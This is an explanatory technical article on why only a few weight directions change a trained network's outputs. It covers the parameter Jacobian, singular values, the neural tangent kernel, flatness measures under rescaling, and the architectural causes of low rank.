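# Why few weight directions change a neural network's outputs, and what this says about robustness to weight changes

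## Weights, outputs and the Jacobian that links them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good outputs on example inputs. An engineer may later change them by rounding them to save memory, adding noise or training the network further. Such a change can go in as many independent directions as there are weights, but on a fixed set of inputs, often only a small share of those directions noticeably affects the trained network's outputs.

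Some researchers infer that a trained network tolerates small changes to its weights. They reason that if most directions in weight space don't affect the outputs, a random shift in the weights should have almost no effect. This inference relies on the parameter Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The main difficulty is determining how many directions have no effect and how much a random shift still changes the outputs.

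### Origin of the argument

The argument developed on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety work. In a post there, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar (2022) considered networks with more weights than training examples and asked which weight settings give identical outputs on the training set. Those settings form a surface in the space of all weights. Each training example imposes one constraint, which removes at most one dimension from the surface except at unusual points. Where constraints overlap, the surface can keep extra dimensions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained in a comment on the post that with N weights and k examples, there are always at least N − k independent directions in which an infinitesimal step leaves training performance unchanged. Another solution may have N − k + 5 such directions if five of the examples add no new constraint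 there.

In August 2022 McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq followed with a post that related the breadth of the region around a solution to the number and size of the independent components in the network's gradient. Two years later Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether a changed network still gives the same outputs, rather than whether it scores as well as the original. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, begin by inferring, much as the earlier work did, that a trained network lies in a broad, nearly flat region because it is insensitive to many weight directions.

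In 2022, people were interested in robustness to weight changes because they wanted to explain training. If good weights fill a broad region, gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that trains most networks) might find it more easily, and many suspected that networks from broad regions also do better on new data. People interested in AI safety also hoped that understanding what makes a region broad might let them tell which kinds of behavior, including deceptive behavior, training tends to produce. Shah gave that as the reason to care, but added that the evidence he had seen was not conclusive.

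*Broad Basins and Data Compression*, the write-up of an eight-day research sprint in 2022, examined the argument that a network which compresses its training data needs fewer weights to store it and so leaves more free to vary. Working from pure mathematics, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) conjectured in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* that networks with few effective directions should sit in locally flat regions, which might partly explain the solutions gradient descent favors. Researchers still disagree about whether broad basins predict generalization.

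### The parameter Jacobian

A network computes f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ is the list of all N weights. For n chosen inputs, we stack the n outputs into a single vector F(θ). If the network gives several numbers per input, as a classifier does when it scores ten possible answers, F(θ) includes all of them.

The parameter Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of F(θ) with respect to θ. It has one row per output and one column per weight. A row is the gradient of one output, a list of how fast that output changes as each weight changes; a column lists the effects of one weight on every output. For a small weight change δ,

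F(θ + δ) ≈ F(θ) + Jδ.

The approximation drops everything that depends on the square or higher powers of δ.

A network with three weights is enough to show all the parts. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq used this one:

f(x; θ) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x.

Take the inputs 0 and 2π. The cosine is 1 at both, so the parameter Jacobian is

| Input | Derivative by θ₀ | Derivative by θ₁ | Derivative by θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
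| x = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 2π | 1 | 2π | 1 |

The rows (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2π, 1) point in different directions, so the outputs at 0 and 2π can move independently. The rank of J, which is the number of independent rows, is 2. Since there are three weights, that leaves one direction that changes neither output. This direction is (1, 0, −1), which raises θ₀ and lowers θ₂ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel at both inputs.

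That makes (1, 0, −1) a first-order flat direction, a direction δ with Jδ = 0. It is flat on the chosen inputs, but not on all inputs. At x = π the cosine is −1, so the two weight changes add up, and a step of tδ changes the output by 2t. Adding π to the inputs therefore raises the rank to 3 and leaves no flat direction. Adding 4π instead gives J the row (1, 4π, 1), which is twice the row for 2π minus the row for 0, so the third input adds no new constraint and the rank stays at 2.

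The flat direction in this example is also exactly flat. Because f is linear in its weights, moving any distance along that direction leaves the outputs at 0 and 2π unchanged. Networks are not generally linear in their weights. For example, when both weights of f(x; θ) = θ₁θ₂x are zero, its derivatives with respect to them are also zero. Every direction is therefore first-order flat there, but moving both weights to t changes the output by t²x. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly caution that where the second derivative of the loss is zero, higher-order terms may still change the network.

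### Rank and singular values

The rank of J only separates weight directions that change the outputs from those that don't, and in real networks the effect of a direction is rarely exactly zero. The singular values of J also measure the size of the effect. For any J, there is a set of perpendicular directions in weight space that J maps to perpendicular changes in the stacked outputs. The singular values are the lengths of these changes for a unit step along each direction, and the rank is the number of non-zero singular values.

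In the three-weight example, the Jacobian's singular values are about 6.45, 1.38 and 0. The steepest direction lies almost entirely along θ₁, the slope, because the input 2π multiplies any change in θ₁ by more than six. So although the rank is 2, a small step along one active direction changes the outputs about 4.7 times as much as an equal step along the other.

An effective rank counts only the singular values that matter, under a rule that researchers choose. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) counts those above one thousandth of the largest. Lok also computes a softer measure, which scales the singular values to sum to one, takes their entropy and exponentiates it. By this softer measure, the three-weight example has an effective rank of about 1.6. Matveev and colleagues keep eigenvalues above one millionth of the largest, which is the same cutoff as Lok's thousandth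 because their eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values.

Two networks with identical outputs on every input can have different effective ranks. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive signal through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Matveev and colleagues show that this rescaling preserves the rank of J but generally changes its singular values, which determine the effective rank.

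Hebbar calls the rows of J "behavioral gradients" and arranges them as columns, which gives the transpose of J. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) define functional dimension as the number of linearly independent ways in which changing the weights can change the network's function. They measure it on a given sample of inputs by the rank of J. Lok uses the term "functional rank". Papers also use "low rank" to describe weight matrices and tables of a layer's activations, but the ranks of those matrices are different quantities from the rank of J.

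For a network of practical size, J is too large to write out. Lok's largest model has 857 million weights. For a batch of two passages of 128 tokens (word pieces) each, it gives a score to each of 50,257 possible next tokens at every position. That makes 12.9 million outputs, so J would have about 10¹⁶ entries. One can instead compute the product of J with a chosen weight direction, which gives the first-order effect on all the outputs of moving the weights in that direction.

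Rank also doesn't measure how good the outputs are. Lok added 36 blocks of layers to a language model, with each block adding one independent direction, and then trained the model on other text. All 36 directions stayed independent, but the model's perplexity on the original text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 28 to 481.

### The feature map and the neural tangent kernel

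The feature map φ sends any input x, including inputs outside the chosen set, to the gradient of the output at x with respect to all the weights. The rows of J are the values of φ at the chosen inputs. In the example, φ(x) = (1, x, cos x), and the two rows are φ(0) and φ(2π).

The inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) measures how similarly the outputs at x and x′ respond to a change of weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this quantity the neural tangent kernel. Its values on the chosen inputs form the matrix JJᵀ, whose non-zero eigenvalues are the squares of the non-zero singular values of J, so this matrix has the same rank as J. The rows and columns of JJᵀ correspond to outputs, whereas those of JᵀJ correspond to weights.

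The kernel determines how training on one input changes the outputs at others. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira et al., 2023) derives this from gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The output at x changes at a rate equal to the sum, over the training inputs, of each input's error signal times the kernel between that input and x. In the three-weight example, suppose training raises the output at 0 by moving the weights along that input's gradient, from θ to θ + s(1, 0, 1). The output at 0 rises by 2s, and so does the output at 2π, because the kernel between the two inputs is also 2. The output at π does not change, because the kernel between 0 and π is 1 − 1 = 0.

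All of this holds at one setting of the weights. Jacot and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the network, the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. At finite width, both the kernel and J change as the weights change. A parameter Jacobian computed after training therefore describes the network near the trained weights, and the size of the region where it remains accurate has to be measured.

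"Feature" has another common meaning, which causes trouble here. Researchers who study the inside of networks often use it for something a network has picked out in its input, and they look for it in the hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The feature map is a different object. Bushnaq and colleagues write out the connection for an ordinary layered network. Let hⱼ be the activation of unit j and pᵢ the total signal arriving at unit i in the next layer. Then the derivative of the output with respect to the weight between them is

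(∂f/∂pᵢ) · hⱼ.

The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the sending unit's activation multiplied by a measure of how strongly the output depends on the receiving unit. These derivatives are the entries of the feature map, one for each weight. A layer of 100 units that feeds a layer of 50 has only 100 activations per input, but the weights between the two layers contribute 5,000 entries to the feature map.

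The gradient and the activations sometimes nearly coincide. In a final layer that only takes a weighted sum, the factor ∂f/∂pᵢ equals 1, so the gradient with respect to those weights is the list of hidden activations. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a retrospective on the 2022 discussions, describes the simplest case of a linear network, where J consists only of the inputs. It also describes cases where the gradient and the activations differ, such as an attention layer (the part of a language model that weighs earlier tokens against each other) whose weighting has saturated. The activations there can still be informative, but almost no gradient passes through.

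### The argument in four steps

With these terms, the inference from few active directions to a robust network goes as follows.

1. The parameter Jacobian has low rank: few of its singular values, compared with the number of weights, are non-zero or large enough to matter. This needs a cause, and part of the cause can be trivial. Two inputs with one output each allow a rank of at most 2, whatever a network with a million weights has learned. Low rank tells us something about the network only when the inputs are numerous enough that the rank could have been much higher.

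2. A random weight change therefore lies mostly in first-order flat directions. For isotropic noise, which has no preferred direction, this is true on average once the rank is far below the number of weights. (The three-weight example is too small to show it: only a third of the squared length of a random step falls along (1, 0, −1), on average.) Plenty of real weight changes are not random. A plain gradient-descent step on the chosen inputs is a combination of the rows of J, so it has no component in the flat directions at all.

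3. The outputs on the chosen inputs therefore barely move, to first order. Here the sizes of the singular values come in, and rank leaves them open. A small share of a step can do a great deal of damage if it falls where J stretches strongly. "To first order" also sets aside the curvature of the network's response, which grows in importance with the size of the step.

4. The network's behavior and its loss, the number that training drives down, are therefore robust. Outputs and loss are different things: a network can change its answers and keep the same average loss, and how a small movement of the outputs changes the loss depends on the loss function and its second derivatives (the Hessian). Behavior on inputs outside the chosen set needs an argument of its own, as the output at π shows.

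## From low rank to a small average effect

To first order, only the part of a random weight change that lies outside the flat directions shifts the outputs. The size of the shift depends on the singular values.

### Average and worst-case effects

Write the singular values as s₁, s₂ and so on, from the largest down, and let cᵢ be the component of a weight change δ along the direction that belongs to sᵢ. The resulting output changes are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

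‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ = s₁²c₁² + s₂²c₂² + …

Here ‖Jδ‖ is the length of the vector Jδ. Flat directions add nothing to the sum because their singular values are zero. In *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020) use this expression to predict how a network responds to damaged weights. They use JᵀJ to measure distance, so that the length of a weight change is the size of its effect on the outputs.

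Now let δ be isotropic noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. Each cᵢ² then averages σ², whatever direction it belongs to, and the average squared output change is

σ²(s₁² + s₂² + …) = σ² tr(JJᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. It is enough that the changes to different weights are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance σ². The formula gives the total over all the outputs in F(θ); dividing by the number of outputs gives the mean squared change per output.

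JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, and each of its diagonal entries is the squared length of one output's gradient. The average effect therefore depends on the lengths of the gradients, not on the angles between them. Rank is the number of linearly independent gradients. For example, a network with two outputs and two weights has two gradients, each with two entries. If both gradients are (1, 0), the rank is 1 and the singular values are √2 and 0. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rank is 2 and both singular values are 1. The trace is 2 in both cases, so the same noise causes the same average squared change, 2σ², but the two outputs move together in the rank-1 case and independently in the rank-2 case.

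This complicates the 2022 argument in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, which attributes flat regions to linear dependence between the gradients for different inputs. If the gradients keep their lengths, such dependence doesn't reduce the average first-order effect of isotropic noise.

The three-weight network from the previous section behaves the same way. On the inputs 0 and 2π, its kernel has a trace of about 43.5. Adding the input 4π raises the trace to about 203 but leaves the rank at 2. The mean squared change per output also roughly triples, from 21.7σ² to 67.8σ².

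One can also fix the total length of the random change, ρ, instead of the noise on each weight. The squared length ρ² then spreads evenly, on average, over N perpendicular directions, so each cᵢ² averages ρ²/N and the average squared output change is

ρ² tr(JJᵀ) / N.

Averaging the rise in the loss over random directions also involves dividing by the number of weights, as in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022).

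The worst weight change of length ρ lies entirely along the steepest direction and moves the outputs by ρs₁. Shifting any of its squared length to another direction would multiply that part by a smaller or equal factor, so the outputs would move no further.

If J has rank r, the sum of its squared singular values is at most r times s₁². By the two formulas, the worst change therefore moves the outputs at least √(N/r) times as far as a typical random change of the same length. For a million weights and a rank of 100, that factor is at least 100. Low rank guarantees a wide gap between the typical and the worst effect, but it doesn't determine the size of either. Raghavan and colleagues found such a gap in image classifiers, where random changes barely lowered accuracy and chosen changes of the same length lowered it severely.

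### Three networks with 1,000 weights

Suppose three networks each have N = 1,000 weights and 1,000 outputs on the chosen inputs, and we add noise of size σ = 0.1 to every weight. The whole random change then has a typical (root-mean-square) length of σ√N ≈ 3.16, so the fair comparison is with the worst change of that length.

| Network | Non-zero singular values | Typical output change | Worst output change |
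|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten, each equal to 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| B | ten, each equal to 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| C | one thousand, each equal to 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A and B have the same rank, and 99% of the independent directions are flat in both. The part of the noise in the ten active directions also has the same typical length, 0.32. A leaves that length unchanged, but B multiplies it by ten, so low rank alone is not sufficient for average robustness.

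C has no flat directions, but random noise disturbs it no more than it disturbs A, so low rank isn't necessary for a small average effect either. C is also much safer against a change chosen to disrupt its outputs. All its singular values are equal, so every change of length 3.16 moves its outputs by exactly 0.32.

A and C both have trace 10 but distribute it differently. If the trace is T and the rank is r, the largest singular value is at least √(T/r), so the worst weight change of length ρ moves the outputs by at least ρ√(T/r). Lowering the rank at a fixed trace raises this lower bound. But high rank alone does not protect a network. A network with one singular value just below √10 and 999 tiny ones could have full rank and the same trace as A and C, and its worst output change would be about 10.

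Low rank also makes the effect of random noise less predictable. With Gaussian noise, the squared output change in A has a standard deviation of about 45% of its mean, because it is the sum of only ten random terms. In C, which has a thousand such terms, the figure is about 4.5%.

Raghavan and colleagues explain robustness by combining the share of active directions with the size of their effects. They call a direction vulnerable if its eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which is the squared singular value, exceeds 0.001. For a random change of given length, they bound the average squared effect by the product of the squared length, the fraction of vulnerable directions and the largest eigenvalue. (This leaves out the other directions, which add at most a thousandth of the squared length.) For a change of length 1, the bound is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. The fraction of vulnerable directions is 1% in both,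 so the difference comes entirely from the largest eigenvalue.

Size also matters more than number when one freezes weight directions instead of adding noise to them. *The role of parameter Jacobians in the stability of network outputs* (Jeong, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's linear approximation, F(θ) + Jδ, with J held constant throughout training, to compare training in all weight directions with training in a chosen subset. Each output direction that matters for the task has a corresponding gradient in weight space. If the frozen directions contain at most a fraction ε of each gradient's length, the two training runs differ by at most an amount proportional to ε over any fixed training time, however many directions are frozen. In A, freezing all 990 flat directions would change nothing, but freezing one of the ten active directions would stop the linearized network from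 learning along the output direction it controls.

### Noise per weight and noise of fixed length

Noise of size σ on each of N weights has a typical total length of σ√N. For one network, fixing the noise size per weight is therefore nearly interchangeable with fixing the total length. But in networks with different numbers of weights, the same σ gives different typical lengths.

Noise of a fixed size per weight suits many physical sources of error. For example, rounding every weight to a grid with equal steps gives each weight an error whose size depends on the step, so a network with more weights has more total error. Fixing the length of the whole change is more natural for studying what happens at a given distance from the trained weights. Raghavan and colleagues used random changes of length 1. One of their networks, a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, has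 about 267,000 weights, so a change of length 1 moves a typical weight by about 0.002.

If A gains another 9,000 weights that have no effect on any output, J gains 9,000 columns of zeros, and the share of flat directions rises from 99% to 99.9%. With noise of 0.1 on every weight, the typical output change is still 0.32, because the ten active directions receive as much noise as before. But with a random change of length 3.16, the typical output change falls to 0.1, because 90% of the squared length is now on the unused weights.

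Unused weights do not make a network safer against a weight change chosen to do the most harm. The worst change of length 3.16 still moves the outputs by 3.2. If the allowed length grows with the typical length of the noise, from 3.16 to 10, the worst change moves the outputs by 10.

The claim that a random step barely changes the outputs because most directions are flat therefore depends on holding the step's length fixed. If the noise per weight is fixed instead, the share of flat directions can approach 100% while the typical output change stays the same.

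Widening a real network does more than add unused weights, but it changes the average effect of random weight changes in a similar way. Jeong and colleagues recount that the neural tangent kernel of a very wide network approaches a fixed limit under the usual scaling of the weights. Its trace on a given set of inputs therefore approaches a fixed number. The average first-order effect of noise with fixed σ levels off at a positive value, even as the network gains weights and the share of flat directions grows. For a random change of fixed length, the average squared effect shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

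### The same function at different weights

The average effect of noise also depends on how a network's weights encode its function. For example, the network f(x; θ) = w₂w₁x has two weights. At x = 1, its derivative is w₂ with respect to w₁ and w₁ with respect to w₂. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x for every input.

| (w₁, w₂) | J | Rank | Mean squared change, noise σ on each weight | Mean squared change, noise σ times each weight |
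|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) | 1 | 100.01σ² | 2σ² |

The function and the rank are the same at both settings, but equal noise on each weight has a mean squared effect 50 times as large at (10, 0.1). Nearly all of that effect comes from the noise on w₂. Noise that is small relative to a weight of 1 is large relative to a weight of 0.1, and the network then multiplies the error by 10. The function and the rank are therefore not enough to predict the average effect of isotropic noise.

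Noise proportional to each weight removes the difference. The noise's effect depends on each weight multiplied by the corresponding derivative, and that product is w₁w₂ for both weights. The product stays at 1 along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 because one weight grows by the same ratio as the other shrinks.

The rescaling of ReLU units described earlier has the same effect. Let α be the factor that multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias, S_in the sum of squared derivatives for those parameters, and S_out the sum for the outgoing weights. After rescaling, their contribution to the trace is

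S_in/α² + α²S_out.

This quantity has no upper limit, since a large or small enough α can make it arbitrarily large. Its lower limit is 2√(S_in · S_out), which the setting (1, 1) reaches in the two-weight example. Rescaling ReLU units can thus make a network arbitrarily fragile to isotropic noise without changing what it computes, but it can't make it arbitrarily robust.

### The rescaling objection to flatness

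Researchers already knew this problem from work on the suspected link between flat minima and performance on new data. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling a ReLU network changes the usual measures of flatness but not the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function perform equally well on new data, so a measure that ranks them differently can't explain that performance by itself.

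They examined several measures, and rescaling undermines each in a different way. For the Hessian, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α divides the second derivatives for the first layer by α² and multiplies those for the second by α². Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is as large as we like.

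The problem can involve many steep directions. If the Hessian at a minimum has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, an equivalent network exists in which at least r − n eigenvalues are arbitrarily large. In a network with many layers and one small layer, these can be most of the non-zero eigenvalues.

Another measure of sharpness is the highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues scale down the first layer until the norm of its weights is ε, and scale up the second to compensate. A change of length ε can then set the whole first layer to zero, so that the network's output no longer depends on its input. The rescaled network therefore counts as sharp by this measure, even though it computes the same function as the original.

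The volume of the connected region with nearly minimal loss fails for a different reason. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum with a non-zero weight in each layer, because the rescaled copies extend infinitely far. The volume therefore can't distinguish between these minima. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests weighting the volume by the distribution used to initialize the weights. Adding a penalty on large weights to the loss also works, because the copies then no longer have equal loss.

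Changing the formula for the weights has even stronger effects. Weight normalization, a common training technique, writes a weight vector as a scale s times v/‖v‖, so multiplying v by any positive number leaves the weight vector unchanged. The same amount of noise on the entries of v changes the weight vector less when v is longer. Every minimum therefore has equivalents that are arbitrarily flat with respect to v, and others that are arbitrarily sharp. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness means little until one specifies the parametrization, but not that it is useless.

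For robustness to weight changes, the strength of the objection depends on how storage errors scale with the weights. If the errors have the same size on every weight, the network at (10, 0.1) is less robust than the one at (1, 1), and its outputs move about seven times as far. The measure's dependence on coordinates then reflects a real difference between the stored networks. But rounding to a floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so its errors are roughly proportional to the weights, and the two networks are about equally robust to it.

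### Measures that survive rescaling

Most replies to Dinh and colleagues measure a weight change relative to the size of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a Hessian-based measure by the squared length of the weights. In the two-weight example with loss ½(f − 1)², the second derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂², and multiplying it by w₁² gives 1 at both settings. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) develops a measure for one chosen layer and proves that rescaling leaves it unchanged if all the weights into the same unit of that layer change by the same factor.

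Adaptive sharpness, proposed in 2021, applies the idea to worst-case changes. Ordinary worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss over all weight changes up to length ρ. As *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates it, the adaptive version limits the length of the change after dividing it by a scale taken from the weights. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines average-case and worst-case forms for any choice of scales, one per weight.

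*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) expands the loss for noise scaled by the size of each weight. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves half the squared noise level times a sum over the weights, where each term is the squared weight times the loss's second derivative with respect to that weight. This sum is the Hessian's trace with the same correction that equalized the two settings in the table. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) relied mainly on two scale-invariant measures, relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm, so that layer-wise rescaling could not distort its comparisons.

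Making noise proportional to each weight's size doesn't remove every dependence on coordinates. A linear network with two hidden units, f(x) = (u₁w₁ + u₂w₂)x, shows why. It computes f(x) = x when u₁ and w₁ are 1 and the other two weights are 0, and also when all four weights are 1/√2. The second setting is a rotation of the first. At x = 1, isotropic noise has a mean squared effect of 2σ² at both settings, while proportional noise has an effect of 2σ² at the first and σ² at the second. Rotation can therefore change the effect of proportional noise, though rescaling can't, and the reverse is true for isotropic noise. Attention layers can be rescaled or rotated without changing their output, because it depends on the product of two weight matrices and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

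A more thorough remedy measures weight changes by their effect on the network's predictions. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that multiplying a group of parameters by k while keeping the function the same divides the size of the corresponding Jacobian by k, which makes it hard to compare the sensitivity of different kinds of layers. They instead measure distance with the Fisher information matrix, which captures how far a small parameter change shifts the predicted probabilities. For a chosen quantity such as the loss, they find the largest squared change per unit of squared distance and prove that the result is the same in any smooth coordinates. The Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues whenever there are more parameters than classes, so they first discard the directions that don't affect the predictions.

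The preprint *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) also measures sharpness with the Fisher matrix, and claims that its measure is invariant under any smooth change of the weights that preserves the function. It adds that such changes can make the ordinary Hessian trace arbitrarily large or small. "Arbitrarily small" is too strong, because in the two-weight example the trace at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which can't fall below 2 while w₁w₂ = 1.

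*Flatness After All?* (2025) argues that flatness is meaningful only after choosing how to measure lengths and angles in weight space. Any such choice gives a measure of flatness that doesn't depend on the coordinates, as long as one converts the lengths and angles along with the weights when changing coordinates. The choice should suit the task, and it can determine whether a sharp or a flat minimum is preferable.

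If the outputs are numbers with Gaussian errors of variance 1, the Fisher matrix on the chosen inputs is JᵀJ. Noise of equal size in every direction, as measured by this matrix, has standard deviation σ/sᵢ along active direction i, so each active direction adds σ² to the average squared output change. The total is σ² times the rank. With σ = 0.1, the typical output change is now 0.32 for both A and B, and 3.2 for C, which becomes the most fragile of the three. Rank alone determines the average effect here, but only because noise defined this way is smaller along steep directions. Rounding and hardware errors aren't reduced along steep directions, so the result can't show that a low-rank network tolerates them.

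## What makes the Jacobian low-rank

The Jacobian can be low-rank because of the choice of inputs, the weights that training found, or the network's architecture. The cause determines how many weight directions are flat and whether they stay flat on other inputs.

### Fewer outputs than weights

The rank of J can't exceed its number of rows, which is the number of inputs times the number of outputs per input. The small digit classifier from the previous section has about 267,000 weights and ten outputs. On 100 images its J has rank at most 1,000, so more than 99.6% of the weight directions are flat.

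*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes the extreme case of a single input. In a two-layer network, one can multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and then adjust the second layer to restore the output for that input, provided the hidden activations are never all zero. This adjustment generally doesn't restore the output for other inputs.

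The bound no longer restricts the rank once there are more outputs than weights. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, which would give the classifier 600,000 outputs. Language models reach this point with less data because they score every possible next token. For Lok's largest model, 67 batches of the size described earlier, or about 17,000 tokens, give more outputs than the model has weights. If J still has low rank on that much data, something other than the number of outputs must make the gradients dependent.

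### Dependent activations and backward gradients

A weight matrix W turns the activations h of one layer into the signals p = Wh that arrive at the next. As described earlier, the derivative of an output f with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is (∂f/∂pᵢ)hⱼ. Let g be the list of derivatives ∂f/∂pᵢ, known as the backward gradient because software computes it by working back from the output. The derivatives of f with respect to all the entries of W form the matrix

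∂f/∂W = g hᵀ.

This is the outer product of g and h, whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢhⱼ. Each pair of an input and an output gives one such matrix, and its entries fill the columns for W in one row of J.

Suppose that, over all the chosen inputs, h stays within an r-dimensional subspace and g within an s-dimensional subspace. Then each h is a linear combination of r fixed vectors u₁, …, uᵣ, and each g is a linear combination of s fixed vectors v₁, …, vₛ. Every g hᵀ is therefore a linear combination of the same r·s matrices vⱼuᵢᵀ, so the columns of J that belong to W have rank at most r·s.

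Suppose W is a 100 × 100 matrix whose activations span r = 20 dimensions and whose backward gradients span s = 10. Then at most 20 × 10 = 200 of the 10,000 weight directions affect the outputs to first order, and at least 9,800 are flat. As fractions, the activations fill 20% of their space and the gradients 10% of theirs, so at most 20% × 10% = 2% of the weight directions are active.

The 9,800 directions come from two overlapping groups. To first order, a change D to the matrix moves an output by gᵀDh. This is zero if D sends every activation vector to zero, which leaves 80 free directions for each of the 100 receiving units, or 80 × 100 = 8,000. It is also zero if D changes the signals only in ways that don't affect the outputs, which gives 90 × 100 = 9,000 directions. The groups share 80 × 90 = 7,200 directions, so together they span 8,000 + 9,000 − 7,200 = 9,800.

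Bushnaq and colleagues derive the two groups separately. They show that each linear dependence among a layer's activations gives as many flat directions as the next layer has units. For example, suppose h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every input. If a unit in the next layer has its weights from units 1 and 2 raised by t and its weight from unit 3 lowered by t, the signal it receives doesn't change. The same adjustment works for every unit in that layer. On the chosen inputs, these directions are exactly flat however far the weights move, but directions that rely only on the backward gradients may not stay flat at a finite distance.

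The bound r·s can be well above the true number of active directions, because each h is paired only with the g from the same input. With 50 inputs and one output, J has 50 rows, so its rank is at most 50 even if r·s is 200. For a whole network, the rank of J is at most the sum of r·s over all the weight matrices. Most current language models are transformers, which apply each matrix at every token position. The gradient for each matrix is therefore a sum of outer products, which still lies in the span of the r·s matrices if r and s count the dimensions over all positions.

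Linear layers can make backward gradients dependent. In a network with one output and no ReLU units, g is the same vector on every input, so s is 1 and a 100 × 100 matrix has at most 100 active directions. A language model's scores are dependent for a similar reason. A final matrix computes all the scores at one position from a single hidden vector, so the gradients passed back to that vector span no more dimensions than the vector has entries, however many tokens the model scores.

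Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that a dimension missing between two later layers must be missing from the backward gradients of every earlier layer. This is true of linear layers of equal width, but ReLU units can restore the missing dimension. For example, if f = ReLU(q₁) + ReLU(q₂), the derivatives of f with respect to the two ReLU outputs are always (1, 1), which span only one of two dimensions. The derivatives with respect to q₁ and q₂ are (1, 0) when only the first unit is on and (0, 1) when only the second is, so they span both dimensions.

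In real networks, activations are almost never exactly linearly dependent. But if the activations along some direction have a small typical size a, changing the weights by t along that direction changes the next layer's signals by about ta. If the outputs change by about as much as those signals, the weights can change by about √ε/a before the mean squared output change reaches ε. With a = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, they can change by about 10.

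All these directions are flat only on the chosen inputs. On a new input whose activations leave the r-dimensional subspace, the 8,000 directions from the first group can change the output. Many training runs include weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this pushes the unused parts of W toward zero, so the trained network does not respond to kinds of activity that were absent in training. Adding random noise to W makes those parts non-zero again.

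### ReLU units that fire on the same inputs

A ReLU unit is linear on the inputs where it is on and outputs zero on the rest. If several units in a layer are on for exactly the same inputs, the whole group is linear on those inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call such units synchronized. Mixing their incoming weights with an invertible matrix C that has no negative entries, and their outgoing weights with C⁻¹, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. On any input, the signals into the units are either all positive or all non-positive, and mixing them with non-negative coefficients preserves this. The units are therefore on for the same inputs as before, and C⁻¹ undoes the mixing.

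A network with four weights shows the effect:

f(x; θ) = a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x).

If w₁ and w₂ are both positive, both units fire when x is positive, and the output is then (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x. Only one combination of the weights matters, so J has rank 1 and three directions are flat. If w₂ is negative, the second unit fires when x is negative instead. The output then depends on a₁w₁ and a₂w₂ separately, so J has rank 2 when the inputs include both signs, and only the two directions that rescale a unit remain flat.

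A block of k synchronized units has k² free directions if the incoming weight matrix has full rank. A layer of 100 units with 100 different firing patterns therefore has 100 free directions, all of them rescalings. Ten blocks of ten units have 1,000, and a layer whose units all fire together has 10,000. That last layer behaves as if it were linear. Two 100 × 100 matrices with no ReLU units between them have 20,000 weights but act as a single matrix with 10,000, which leaves 10,000 free directions.

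The r·s count for a single matrix can miss these directions, because changing either matrix alone would alter the outputs. In other cases, the counts overlap because the block's incoming activations are low-dimensional. Bushnaq and colleagues then replace k with the number of dimensions those activations span, which avoids counting a direction twice.

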